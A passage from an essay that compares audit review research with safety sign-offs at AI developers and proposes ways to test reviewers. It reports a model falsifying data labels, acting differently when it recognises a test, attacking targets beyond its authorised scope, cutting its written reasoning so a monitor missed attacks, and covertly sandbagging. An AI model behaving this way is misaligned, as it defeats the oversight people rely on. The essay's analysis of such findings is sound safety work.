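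For example, the senior could tell Sam to check the delivery dates because the conclusion about payables depends on them, or because the file has to show when the goods arrived. Both notes require the same check, but Sam might take the second to mean that the senior mainly wants a date in the file. Lambert's dissertation, *Closing review notes*, reports that preparers detected the most errors when the review was timely and the notes gave reasons related to the conclusion. The article probably grew out of the dissertation, so the two aren't independent evidence.

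Delay also led to more over-documentation, which includes recording work that nobody did. A false record is worse than an unanswered note, because the reviewer can see from an open note that a question remains. If Sam falsely writes that the delivery dates agree, the senior closes the note and the manager sees a problem that two people appear to have dealt with.

A late review may have these effects because the preparer has moved to another client and forgotten the details, or because the preparer thinks the reviewer no longer cares much about the answer. A firm could address the first problem by scheduling time for corrections, and the second by having the reviewer ask to see the new evidence. Either way, a manager who lets workpapers pile up during busy season may get worse corrections and have less time to find errors.

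No single wording is likely to suit every preparer. A study of novice auditors summarised by the American Accounting Association found that how negative feedback was framed significantly affected their reactions and performance, but the effect depended on how receptive they were to feedback in general.

### Whom reviewers coach

Reviewers can also use notes to teach, and one of the people who rated the notes in *Coaching Today's Auditors* described three ways to do it. A reviewer can tell the preparer how to fix a problem, fix it and explain the change, or ask a question that makes the preparer work out the answer. Fixing the problem directly ensures it gets corrected, but the reviewer has then written part of the workpaper, and only the next level up can check that part independently.

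Andiola, Brazel, Downey and Schaefer conclude that the 132 seniors coached Sam more when Sam came from their own office or was likely to return the next year. The average coaching scores don't show this. On a scale from 1 to 10, the raters gave the notes an average of 3.63 when Sam was local and 3.70 when Sam was abroad, and 3.70 when Sam was likely to return and 3.63 when not.

The conclusion rests instead on a statistical model with several steps. Seniors felt closer to a local Sam (3.35 against 2.10 on a seven-point scale), those who felt closer expected Sam to benefit more from the review, and those who expected more benefit wrote notes with more coaching. The strengths of these three links, in standard deviations, were 0.46, 0.18 and 0.33. Multiplying them gives about 0.03, or roughly a tenth of a point on the coaching scale. The indirect effect of Sam's likely return, through the senior's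 expectation of benefiting personally from coaching, is about the same size. Both indirect effects were statistically significant, but they are so small that a firm that kept its teams together only to improve coaching should expect little improvement.

The seniors saw more personal benefit in coaching someone who would return, rating it 6.83 out of 10, compared with 5.89 for someone who would not. In practice, they often can't expect the person to return. The researchers cite Christensen and Newton (2017), who found that people who had not worked on the same audit the year before charged about half of a team's hours.

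Coaching correlates with finding seeded errors, but the correlation doesn't show that coaching improves detection, and it accounts for only about 12% of the variation in errors found. Reviewers can also find errors without coaching. In one set of notes that the raters scored low, the reviewer told Sam to check documents more carefully, mentioned at least three mistakes, and asked to hear when Sam had redone the work. To test whether coaching improves detection, researchers could randomly assign half of the reviewers to explain each problem to the preparer and the other half to list only corrections. They could then give the notes to real preparers and count how many errors each group corrected, to see whether coaching also helps after the review.

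### Errors found after the review

Reviewers miss many errors, so some are still in the file after everyone has signed it. A junior auditor may later find one while tidying the file or looking something up. Reporting it can be awkward because it exposes both the person who made the error and the reviewer who missed it to criticism.

Gold and colleagues tested what makes auditors willing to report such errors. The 190 auditors whose answers they analysed worked at one of the four largest firms in Germany and had about ten months of audit experience on average. Each auditor read a scenario in which they were putting a file in order before the final quality review and found a mistake in an inventory workpaper. The preparer should have used the errors in a sample to estimate the error in the whole inventory. In the mechanical version the preparer got the arithmetic wrong, and in the conceptual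 version the preparer never made the estimate.

The case gave the auditors reasons to keep quiet. Correcting the mistake brought the client's total overstatement of profit to €998,000, just below the €1,000,000 that the team considered material. The client's president wanted no adjustments, and the partner in charge of the office wanted only essential ones.

The researchers also varied how the office treated mistakes. In an open climate, people discussed errors and helped each other correct them. In a blame climate, the office expected people to get things right the first time, and a mistake could count against them later. Half of the auditors read that they had made the error themselves, and the other half read that a colleague of the same rank had made it. The table shows how likely the auditors said they were to report the error, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each auditor counts in two rows,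 once for the type of error and once for who made it.

| Error | Open climate | Blame climate |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 9.09 | 8.14 |
| Conceptual | 8.48 | 8.53 |
| The auditor's own | 8.65 | 8.80 |
| A colleague's | 8.91 | 7.86 |

The climate affected auditors' willingness to report mechanical errors and colleagues' errors, but not conceptual errors or their own errors. Overall, auditors were slightly more willing to report their own errors than a colleague's (8.73 against 8.39), though the difference was only marginally significant. It came from mechanical errors, where the ratings were 9.09 for their own and 8.14 for a colleague's. They were no more willing to report their own conceptual errors than a colleague's.

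In Gold and colleagues' pilot test, with 176 auditors from other firms, an open climate raised willingness to report by 2.14 points in the version with a conceptual error and by only 0.82 in the version with a mechanical one. They had expected the climate to matter less for conceptual errors, because an auditor who admits to one may look incompetent even in a forgiving office. But the difference between the two effects was only marginally significant, and the comparison is harder to interpret because both versions also contained a second, conceptual error. The evidence that an open climate encourages reporting is stronger than the evidence about which errors it helps with.

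The differences in the main experiment look small partly because a third of the auditors chose the top of the scale. If the ratings were actual chances of reporting, auditors would stay silent about 11% of colleagues' errors in an open climate and 21% in a blame climate, nearly twice as many. Real silence is probably more common, because it costs nothing to promise to report an error in a fictional file. The auditors also didn't have to notice the error, since the case explained it and supplied the correct figure. (These figures come from the 2010 working paper, which its authors labelled preliminary. A journal published the study in 2014.)

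### When extra checking finds nothing

Preparers can also learn from how supervisors treat a false alarm. Professional scepticism requires auditors to question what they are told and examine the evidence critically. If something looks wrong, they should investigate, even though the explanation is often innocent. Investigating takes time and may annoy the client, whatever they find.

Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) found that audit seniors rated a sceptical staff auditor lower when the auditor's extra work uncovered no misstatement. This is an outcome effect, meaning that people judge a decision differently when they know how it turned out. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (2019) with 89 seniors from two large firms, who had all evaluated staff before.

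The seniors appraised a staff auditor, also called Sam, who noticed that a division's revenue had risen by 7% while its workforce and production space had each shrunk by about 20%. Sam investigated, went well over the time budget, and learned that the division had moved some operations overseas. Half of the seniors read that the accounts were correct, and the other half read that the overseas operation was recording revenue too early. In both versions, Sam had seen the same warning signs and decided to investigate.

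On a scale from −5 (below expectations) to +5 (above expectations), Sam's average rating was 3.26 when the work uncovered a misstatement and 1.65 when it didn't. The averages in the comparable part of the 2016 experiment were almost the same, at 3.18 and 1.69. The seniors in the replication had more experience evaluating staff, so experience at their level doesn't seem to remove the effect.

The researchers describe the lower rating as a penalty, but 1.65 is still above "met expectations". Neither group read about a Sam who saw the warning signs and ignored them, so the experiment doesn't show that ignoring them would earn staff a better rating. Suppose a staff auditor who stays within budget and asks no questions gets a 2. With the ratings in the replication, investigating would improve the auditor's expected rating only if the chance of finding a misstatement was above about 22%. Most warning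 signs probably lead to a misstatement less often than that, but a firm would still want someone to check them.

Supervisors have some reason to care about results. An auditor who spends hours on every oddity and never finds anything may have poor judgment. A supervisor could see this from a record of 30 investigations but can tell little from one, because even a well-chosen investigation will often find nothing.

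Brazel and colleagues also tested a remedy. Some seniors saw a time budget that included an explanation of what had looked wrong, which auditing standards applied and what Sam had done about it. These seniors were somewhat more likely to regard the extra hours as a normal cost of the audit rather than lost time, but the explanation didn't improve Sam's rating. When Sam found nothing, the average rating was 1.67 with the explanation and 1.63 without it. About a fifth of the participants later answered incorrectly when asked whether they had seen an explanation, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

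Two remedies had already failed to remove the effect in the 2016 experiment: having Sam consult the supervisor during the work, and giving the team stronger support from the client's audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit). The explanation in the budget was meant to remind supervisors why Sam had done the work, on the theory that the bias came from missing or forgotten information. If the bias instead comes from supervisors not trying hard enough to be fair, holding them accountable for their appraisals might work better. A firm could also have supervisors rate the decision to investigate before anyone knows the result, though these experiments didn't test that.

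### Reputation and speaking up

Staff auditors with a good reputation may find it easier to raise problems because they expect their supervisor to give them the benefit of the doubt. *The Effect of Staff Auditor Reputation and Reputation Management on Audit Quality* (Blum, Hatfield and Houston, 2018) tested this in two experiments.

In the first experiment, 98 current and former auditors predicted what a new staff auditor, Jack, would do when he realised he was going to exceed his time budget. In one version, Jack had done well on all three of his previous audits, and in another he had done badly on all three. In the third, he had done badly on the first audit and well on the next two, but his current supervisor knew only about the first. This version helps separate Jack's reputation from his ability.

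Participants expected that warning the supervisor would earn Jack a better than acceptable appraisal only if he had a good reputation, but that hiding his extra hours would earn him one whatever his reputation. They also thought a well-regarded Jack would be less likely to hide hours or skip steps than a Jack who had always done badly or one who had improved. They rated him clearly more likely to give a warning than the Jack who had always done badly, but the difference from the Jack who had improved was only marginal. Participants were predicting someone else's behaviour, so their answers show what auditors believe about their firms, which may not match what supervisors do.

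In the second experiment, 52 accounting students met someone playing their supervisor, who praised or criticised their work on a first task. The students then observed an inventory count, where they could ask the warehouse manager for explanations and documents up to ten times. Each request delayed the count and irritated him. Praised students made an average of 4.6 requests, compared with 3.1 for criticised students.

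This result depends on leaving out 17 of the 52 students. They had missed an obvious error in the first task, so the supervisor couldn't comment on how they had handled it. When Blum and colleagues included them, praise and criticism made no difference among students who had missed the error. The two groups had also done different versions of the first task, so the exclusions may have removed different kinds of students from each. Even among the remaining 35, praise may have worked by raising their confidence rather than by making them feel safe with the supervisor.

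If the effect is real, a senior's bad reputation could make review less effective. A manager may sensibly spend more time on the work of a senior with a poor record, but that senior may be less willing to mention, unprompted, a problem that the manager can't see in the file.

Blum and colleagues report that Nelson and Proell (2018) found that supervisors could become irritated during an audit when staff raised issues that might add work, but appreciated this more in the formal evaluation afterwards. Staff see the irritation first, and may decide not to speak up again before they receive the better appraisal. A supervisor could avoid this by thanking the person at once and deciding separately whether the issue justifies more work.

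## How safety sign-offs at AI companies compare with audit review

AI developers' decisions about whether to release a powerful new model involve roles and documents similar enough to those in an audit to make a comparison useful, but it is still an analogy. The experiments on review tested auditors and accounting students. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which researchers plant errors in an AI safety evaluation and count how many the reviewers find.

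### Who prepares, reviews and decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe to release. It sets High and Critical capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Staff test the model and submit the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model reaches a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways severe harm could happen, how well the protections work, and what risk remains.

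The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews both reports. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or recommend stronger safeguards, and it may seek an independent expert's opinion. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate document on how its practices fit Californian and European rules, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

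OpenAI followed this procedure for GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, the advisory group made a recommendation and leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

It is less clear who prepares the evidence. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) followed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided the Preparedness team's work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders in the three risk areas all report to the head of safety. If so, they probably know the views of the person they answer to.

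Several outside organisations tested Astra, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI models. They mostly ran their own tests rather than checking OpenAI's, so they were more like extra preparers than engagement quality reviewers. Under the framework, OpenAI decides whether a release warrants outside testing.

OpenAI doesn't publish the full Safeguards Report because some details could help attackers. Its framework requires it to document the advisory group's decision and reasoning, and employees may request a summary. Audit firms also keep their files confidential, but an inspector can open them and see who reviewed each workpaper and when. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish comparable records, such as the advisory group's questions or the time its members spent reading.

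### Who does the same work at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes Risk Reports to assess danger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out procedures for writing, publishing and externally reviewing them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds its argument from numbered claims, many of them about misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developers did not intend.

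According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger the model adds to what already exists. The Trust advises leadership on major decisions about AI risk and can appoint a majority of the board, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Version 3.0 of the policy required outside review only if Anthropic considered the report significantly redacted and the model was "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the choice of reviewers.

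In October Anthropic went further and agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examine its work from inside. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk team, excluding user data, legal matters and model architecture. METR will publish its analysis. Anthropic can't block publication but can ask METR to black out information in categories agreed beforehand.

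This is closer to an engagement quality review than most outside testing of Astra was, because METR can look at the evidence behind the company's conclusions. But Punto Informatico describes a right to publish, not a power to stop a release. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the Risk Report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. An audit reviewer in that position would still write a review note, because a method that happened to give the right answer this year may not do so next year.

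The table matches the roles as closely as public information allows.

| In an audit | At OpenAI | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Preparer | Researchers who run the tests | Risk assessment team |
| Workpaper | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Risk Report |
| Manager | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers |
| Partner | Leadership, overseen by a board committee | Leadership, with approval from the board and the Trust in some cases |
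| Quality reviewer from outside the team | No close match, as outsiders mostly run their own tests | METR, and other outside reviewers in some cases |
| What the public sees | System card | Risk Report with redactions |

The comparison is weakest at the most senior level. An audit partner works for a different firm from the company being audited, while the leaders who approve an AI model also profit from selling it. They are more like a client's management approving its own accounts.

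An audit also leads to one opinion on one date, whereas AI developers have to decide several times whether a model is safe enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, groups the company's safeguards into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI required its Astra model to pass alignment tests before employees could use it widely. A mistake at that stage could do harm long before anyone signs off a public release.

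### A wrong setting and a wrong inference

Both kinds of error that audit researchers plant can occur in a safety evaluation. OpenAI published the Astra system card on 3 September 2026. Nineteen days later it corrected the model's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had run the evaluation with a wrong configuration. Someone could have found this mechanical error by comparing the settings used with the intended ones. The mistake probably didn't affect the decision to release the model, because HealthBench doesn't measure any of the three dangers in the Preparedness Framework. But an equally ordinary-looking mistake in a test of weapons knowledge could affect such a decision.

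A test of practical laboratory knowledge in the same system card shows how a reviewer could make a conceptual error. Its 60 multiple-choice questions cover aspects of making biological weapons that people usually learn only through experience. OpenAI treats a score of 80%, based on the experts' most common answers, as a sign that a model may have reached the High threshold. Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 63.33%. A reviewer could check the division, see that the score is below 80% and mistakenly conclude that the model lacks the knowledge.

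That conclusion would be wrong, because Astra had declined to answer many of the questions fully. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal is scored as a wrong answer. Counting refusals as correct raises the score to 90%, which implies that Astra refused about 16 questions. Leaving those questions out gives 38 out of 44, or 86%. The first method probably overstates what the model knows, but both scores are above the threshold. The 63% therefore reflects Astra's safety training more than its ability, and someone who bypassed the refusals might get the knowledge.

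OpenAI didn't make this error. It reported both scores and treated Astra as High in biology. It also said the test may be too easy to distinguish between today's models.

A reviewer could make the same mistake with another result in the system card. Astra scored 0% on a test of predicting which proteins bind to a target, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Each problem had five candidates and only one was right, so random picks would average 20%. Astra wasn't told how many were right and may have failed because of how it handled the task. A reviewer should find out why Astra failed before taking the score as reassurance. OpenAI is retiring this test.

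The Risk Report requires a different kind of conceptual check, of how its claims combine. Anthropic claims that its models are "very unlikely" to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It supports this with four narrower claims, rating the possibility as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" in each. Whether these add up to "very unlikely" depends on how far they rest on separate evidence. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% chance of such a misalignment, and each claim halves the odds. Four independent claims would reduce the chance to about 1.5%. If two of them only repeat the evidence of the other two, the chance falls only to about 6%. A reviewer who checks each claim separately could approve all four and miss the overlap.

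### Audit findings that probably apply

Shared blind spots limit what extra reviewers add in AI safety as well as in auditing, because the statistics of pooling judgments apply in any field. Members of OpenAI's advisory group work for the same company and may have similar training, so a group of ten may be much less useful than ten independent reviewers.

Outside tests can also be biased in the same way as the company's, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 2% of real tasks, never does so when it recognises a test, and recognises half of all tests. The company and every outside tester would then all measure a rate of about 1%.

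In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given how often the model recognised tests and how little time Apollo had. In its own simulation of coding work, OpenAI left out cases where either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence, but the check can't catch a model that recognises a test without saying so in its reasoning.

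An outside evaluator can still add a great deal by testing something new. OpenAI's tests found that Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. AISI built a new test, a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) where the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 where they ruled out internet access more explicitly. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, since a model can improve on its predecessor and still exceed its scope in a hard test. AISI cautioned that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and that AISI didn't yet know how much this affected the model's actions.

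Detail also gets lost as findings move up the hierarchy, as it did with Sam's invoices. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, or 0.063%. An adviser who sees only the percentage can't judge whether the flags were on the right tasks. Reading the underlying record can reveal problems that the scores don't show, and so change how much weight a test deserves. In the protein test, OpenAI had meant to hide how many candidates were right, but its analysis of the transcripts found that some earlier versions of the model had worked out the number from a setting whose name included "single_true".

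Research on preparers who know what their superiors want probably applies to safety sign-offs too. Everyone at an AI company knows that the company wants to release its models, so evaluators could unintentionally interpret a doubtful result in favor of release.

Safety testers, like auditors, can be short of time. Apollo tested Astra for three days, and AISI ran out of time to finish testing how well monitoring would work during long tasks. But an AI company can move its own deadline, unlike an auditor facing a client's filing date. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also reported that tighter security had caused great cost and delay to the company's research. Leaders see the effects of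 a delay at once, while the harm from releasing a model too early may appear much later or not at all, so the pressure could still resemble that of an audit deadline.

### Where the analogy is weaker

Review experiments need errors that experts agree are errors. Auditors have accounting rules and standard tests, but much of a safety evaluation has no equivalent. For Astra, OpenAI introduced three new tests of whether a model could help an expert design a new biological threat. It wrote that setting a threshold for each was difficult, and chose preliminary ones after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all three thresholds, and below the threshold on an older test. A reviewer can verify those results but has no standard for checking whether the thresholds are right. Two experts might disagree about the thresholds without either making an error that a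 researcher could count.

The companies also write the rules they apply, whereas an audit manager can consult a standard that someone else wrote. The companies' rules are changing quickly. Anthropic's August Risk Report notes new thresholds for two kinds of danger since the previous report. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to halting development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. When Astra approached that level in August 2026, OpenAI said it needed an approach beyond the existing framework. Its reviewers seem to have had to judge the safeguards while the company was still working out what they should be.

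Reviewers may also never learn whether they were right. If Astra causes no biological disaster, the assessment may have been correct, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried to misuse the model. Auditors get poor feedback too, but companies sometimes correct their accounts and inspectors sometimes reopen files. AI developers mostly learn from incidents, which can show that a company was too confident but seldom that it was too cautious. After its models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, to all training and evaluation in which its most capable models use tools.

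Safety reviewers at AI companies also see too few reports to learn whom to trust. A manager in an audit firm may see dozens of the same auditor's workpapers in a year. Suppose an evaluation team writes four major reports a year, and 30% of its reports contain a serious error. It still has about a 24% chance of writing four sound ones in a row. A better team, with errors in 10% of its reports, has a 66% chance. Even if reviewers found every error, they would learn little from a year of good reports about which team they had, and in practice they will miss some errors. They may therefore rely more on reputation and status, which auditors sometimes mistake for competence.

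The findings about rank are the least likely to apply. Audit managers have usually done the work they review, but OpenAI's advisory group includes leaders from different parts of the company, some of whom may never have run a safety evaluation. They could judge well whether a threat is realistic but miss that a test measured refusals. Technology companies also don't have the same progression from staff to senior to manager, so the audit results don't predict which errors a safety executive will catch.

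### When AI does the preparer's work

People who review safety evaluations are increasingly reviewing work done by AI. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, one AI system simulated the responses of Astra's tools, and an AI monitor classified Astra's behaviour by type and severity. GPT-5.6 Sol compared simulated records with real ones to judge how realistic they were. It picked Astra's simulated record as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The 0.063% figure therefore depends on the judgment of several AI systems, and a human who signs off on it is reviewing those systems as well as Astra.

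Research on auditors suggests that people can trust AI-produced work too little. Holmstrom and Peters report that Commerford and colleagues (2022) found auditors relied less on contradictory evidence from an AI system than on the same evidence from a human specialist. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on why this happens. Highly experienced auditors ranked their professional skills, and tended to put data analytics and IT among the weakest. They then wrote about the importance of either their weakest or their strongest skills, and assessed a discount rate that a client had set too aggressively. A valuation specialist warned all of them about the rate, but the specialist had relied on AI more heavily in some cases than in others.

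Auditors who had written about their weakest skills discounted a specialist's advice more when it relied heavily on AI. They also thought the specialist less competent and became more willing to accept the client's figure. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills didn't react this way, and in a second experiment such auditors gave AI-reliant advice more weight than a neutral group did. Peecher and colleagues conclude that experienced auditors reject such advice partly to protect their self-image.

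The specialist's advice was always sound in these experiments, so they can't show whether auditors would notice bad advice. Writing about their strengths may have helped auditors judge the advice on its merits, or it may have made them more trusting in general. More trust would be dangerous in a safety review, where an AI grader might wrongly report that a model had behaved well. To find out which effect occurred, researchers would have to give some participants AI-supported advice that contains an error.

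Sharing work with AI may not make people as careless as sharing it with a colleague. In *The effects of work division and technology on auditor engagement and performance*, Pearson (2025) assigned accounting students to share a task with a colleague, share it with a technological tool or do it alone. Those who shared it with a colleague performed significantly worse than the other two groups, apparently because they were less engaged. Perhaps people make less effort when they expect another person to take responsibility, which they don't expect of a tool. But the students still did part of the work, whereas someone who receives a finished report from an AI system has much less to do and may also come to regard the system as a colleague.

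Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?* They predict that auditors who hand a task to generative AI will be less motivated afterwards and make worse judgments on the next task. They argue that automation leaves people with less control, less practice and less contact with colleagues. In the first experiment, junior auditors will either estimate a bank's allowance for bad loans or prompt an AI system to do it, then complete a reasoning test and answer questions about their motivation. In the second, more senior auditors will do the same task and then a different one. Some will first rank reasons for enjoying their work, to test whether this offsets the predicted effect.

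The proposal contains no results, so it is not yet evidence that AI makes reviewers worse. A finding that it does would be compatible with Pearson's result, because Pearson measured performance on the shared task and Holmstrom and Peters plan to measure it on the next one. The effect on the next task could matter more for a safety team, because if AI runs the routine tests, people will be left with the hardest judgments and less practice at the work those judgments depend on.

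### AI that knows its reviewer

Preparers tailor their workpapers when they know who will read them, and OpenAI found something similar in Astra, an AI model. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use automated monitors to search that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy server and counted how many successful attacks the monitors caught. The test resembles an audit experiment with seeded errors, but with an automated reviewer.

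When Astra had no information about monitoring, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was present, without asking it to hide anything, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and none for some attacks. The monitor then caught substantially fewer attacks, while one that could also see Astra's actions still caught them all. The first monitor is like a manager who reads only Sam's memo, and the second is like one who also opens the invoices. OpenAI had ordered the attacks, so the result doesn't show how often Astra would attack unprompted.

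Checking a model's actions helps less when the model underperforms on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system had the full record but caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly.

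A low score could therefore mean that a model lacks an ability, refused to use it or concealed it. If the preparer can't tell which, even a careful reviewer won't find the answer in the documentation. OpenAI had to instruct Astra to underperform, so the experiment doesn't show that the model does so without being told, but it does make a low score weaker evidence of safety than it was for earlier models.

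AI could also be a useful reviewer. OpenAI tested Astra on 41 real bugs from its research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, and the model scored 78%. This suggests that AI could find some technical mistakes that a busy human would miss. The score isn't comparable with auditors' detection rates, because the auditors reviewed different material with different errors.

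The part of Anthropic's Risk Report that assesses the danger of misalignment in its own models already includes a review by Claude. Claude may notice a gap in the argument that the staff overlooked. But if the models have a hidden misalignment, that same misalignment could make Claude's review unreliable when Anthropic most needs it.

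## How a layered safety sign-off could be designed and tested

Audit research suggests seven changes to how an AI developer reviews a safety evaluation. Nobody appears to have tested any of them on safety reviewers, so a developer should measure whether they work before relying on them. Some only change the order in which people read things, while others take many hours or can delay a release.

### What reviewers see first

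Reviewers should write down their own view before they read the preparer's conclusion. The preparer could put the test's purpose, settings and results in one file and the interpretation in another. The reviewer would read the results, record what they show and what could make them misleading, and then open the interpretation. The main reason to expect this to help is Church and Schneider's finding that a superior's suggestion made auditors think of fewer alternatives. That support is moderate at best, since those auditors weren't reviewing a finished report. Reviewers would spend extra time on claims that are mostly sound, so a developer could limit this step to the two or three claims on which the release depends.

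Hiding the authors' names at first reading takes little effort, but the evidence for it is weak. It rests mainly on Tan and Jamal's finding that authors' names affected how average managers rated memos, and the experiment didn't measure how many errors the managers found. Hiding names can also weaken review, since Asare and McDaniel found that on complex work, reviewers who knew the preparer caught more wrong conclusions. The developer should therefore reveal the names after the first reading, when reviewers decide what to check again.

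Superiors should keep their preferred answer to themselves until preparers and reviewers have written down theirs. This has fairly strong support, because Wilks, Peecher, Turner and others found that a superior's known view affected how auditors gathered or interpreted evidence. The drawback is that preparers get less guidance from people who may know more than they do. Superiors can still tell them which tests to run and how thoroughly, but not what result to expect. Withholding the preferred answer may help less at an AI developer, where everyone knows the company wants to release its models.

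### Who reviews, and for how long

At least two people with different expertise should each review the whole report. For a test of biological knowledge, one might be a biologist and the other an engineer who has run similar tests. Harding and Trotman found that auditors of different ranks made a better pair than two of the same rank, and Bamber and Ramsay found that reviewers did worse when told to look for only one kind of error. These findings support the design reasonably well for auditors, but less well for AI developers, where people differ in field more than in rank. Carrasco's experiment only weakly supports requiring that a reviewer has done the same kind of work. Having everyone read everything roughly doubles the hours, and each reviewer will spend some of them on pages they understand poorly.

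Adding more than two reviewers may not help much. In software inspection, colleagues read code or a design document to find defects. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which inspections found 57% of defects on average, not far from the rate in audit experiments. It also cites an experiment by Porter and colleagues in which two inspectors did about as well as four, and both groups did better than one inspector. Before adding a third reviewer, a developer should make sure that the first two know different things.

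The developer should also reserve review hours before it sets a release date. For example, it could guarantee reviewers 40 hours over five working days, starting when the preparer hands over the final report. If the report arrives three days late, the decision moves three days later so the reviewers still get their 40 hours. The drawback is a later release, which could be expensive if a competitor is about to release its own model. *Audit Engagement Review* found more mistakes in audit reports that auditors finished close to the filing deadline, which is some evidence that hurrying does harm. But nobody seems to have tested whether reserving hours leads reviewers to find more errors.

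### What happens to objections

The developer should list every review note and keep it open until the reviewer who wrote it has seen new evidence, not just a reply. Any note still open on the day of the decision should go to the person making the decision. Lambert and Agoglia found that staff put less effort into addressing notes from a delayed review, which supports prompt follow-up, but they did not test a list like this one. The list takes some clerical time. It could also backfire if managers judge reviewers by how quickly they close notes, because reviewers could most easily improve their record by writing fewer notes.

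A record of problems does little good if nobody has to act on it. El-Emam and Laitenberger report that AT&T did not reinspect some software modules even though its inspection data indicated that it should. In a survey at Hewlett-Packard, over half of respondents had never reinspected anything. El-Emam and Laitenberger also distinguish checking that an author has dealt with known defects from rereading a document to find defects that everyone missed. Tracking notes helps only with known problems, so the developer also needs a rule for when to order a second review.

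Finally, nobody should get a worse appraisal for raising a reasonable concern that proves unfounded. Auditors get lower ratings when justified extra work uncovers nothing. The evidence for this is strong, since Brazel and colleagues found it in two experiments. According to the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), it happened even when the supervisors had approved the work. There is less evidence on how to prevent it.

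An occasional reward can even make people less willing to investigate. NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021), a university press release, describes three experiments by Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer. In the first, 112 auditors with three to five years of experience read a case with a minor, moderate or severe warning sign. Half also read that they had earlier been rewarded for a costly investigation that found nothing. These auditors were less likely than the others to act on the warning sign. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said the reward had surprised them, and the researchers concluded that they had stopped while they were ahead.

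In the second experiment, 36 professional auditors reacted the same way, but 52 graduate students became more likely to follow up after a reward. Brazel concludes that auditors learn at work to expect no thanks for this kind of effort. The third experiment tested 71 accounting students, half of whom read that their supervisor consistently supported such investigations. That half identified and investigated warning signs more often. But the students in the second experiment had already responded well to a single reward, so this result doesn't show that consistent support would change the behaviour of professionals who have learned to be wary.

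An AI developer should therefore avoid surprise bonuses and have supervisors judge every concern by what the person knew when raising it. This will take up some time, because people with poor judgment will raise concerns too. The choice of supervisor may also matter. NC State reports that, in another study by the same researchers, auditors who had worked where juniors and seniors consulted one another were more likely to reward appropriate scepticism.

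### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

Harding and colleagues found that reviewers tend to be overconfident, so a developer can't find out how good its reviewers are by asking them. It can test them with seeded errors instead. Real mistakes make good models for these. Gold and colleagues based the error in their experiment on a fault that PCAOB inspectors had found in a real audit. A developer could do the same with mistakes it has had to correct in its own published evaluations.

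A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors reviewers find. If they find 10 of 20 seeded errors, their detection rate in the test is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval for their normal rate on such errors runs from about 30% to 70%. If they find 40 of 80, the interval narrows to about 39% to 61%.

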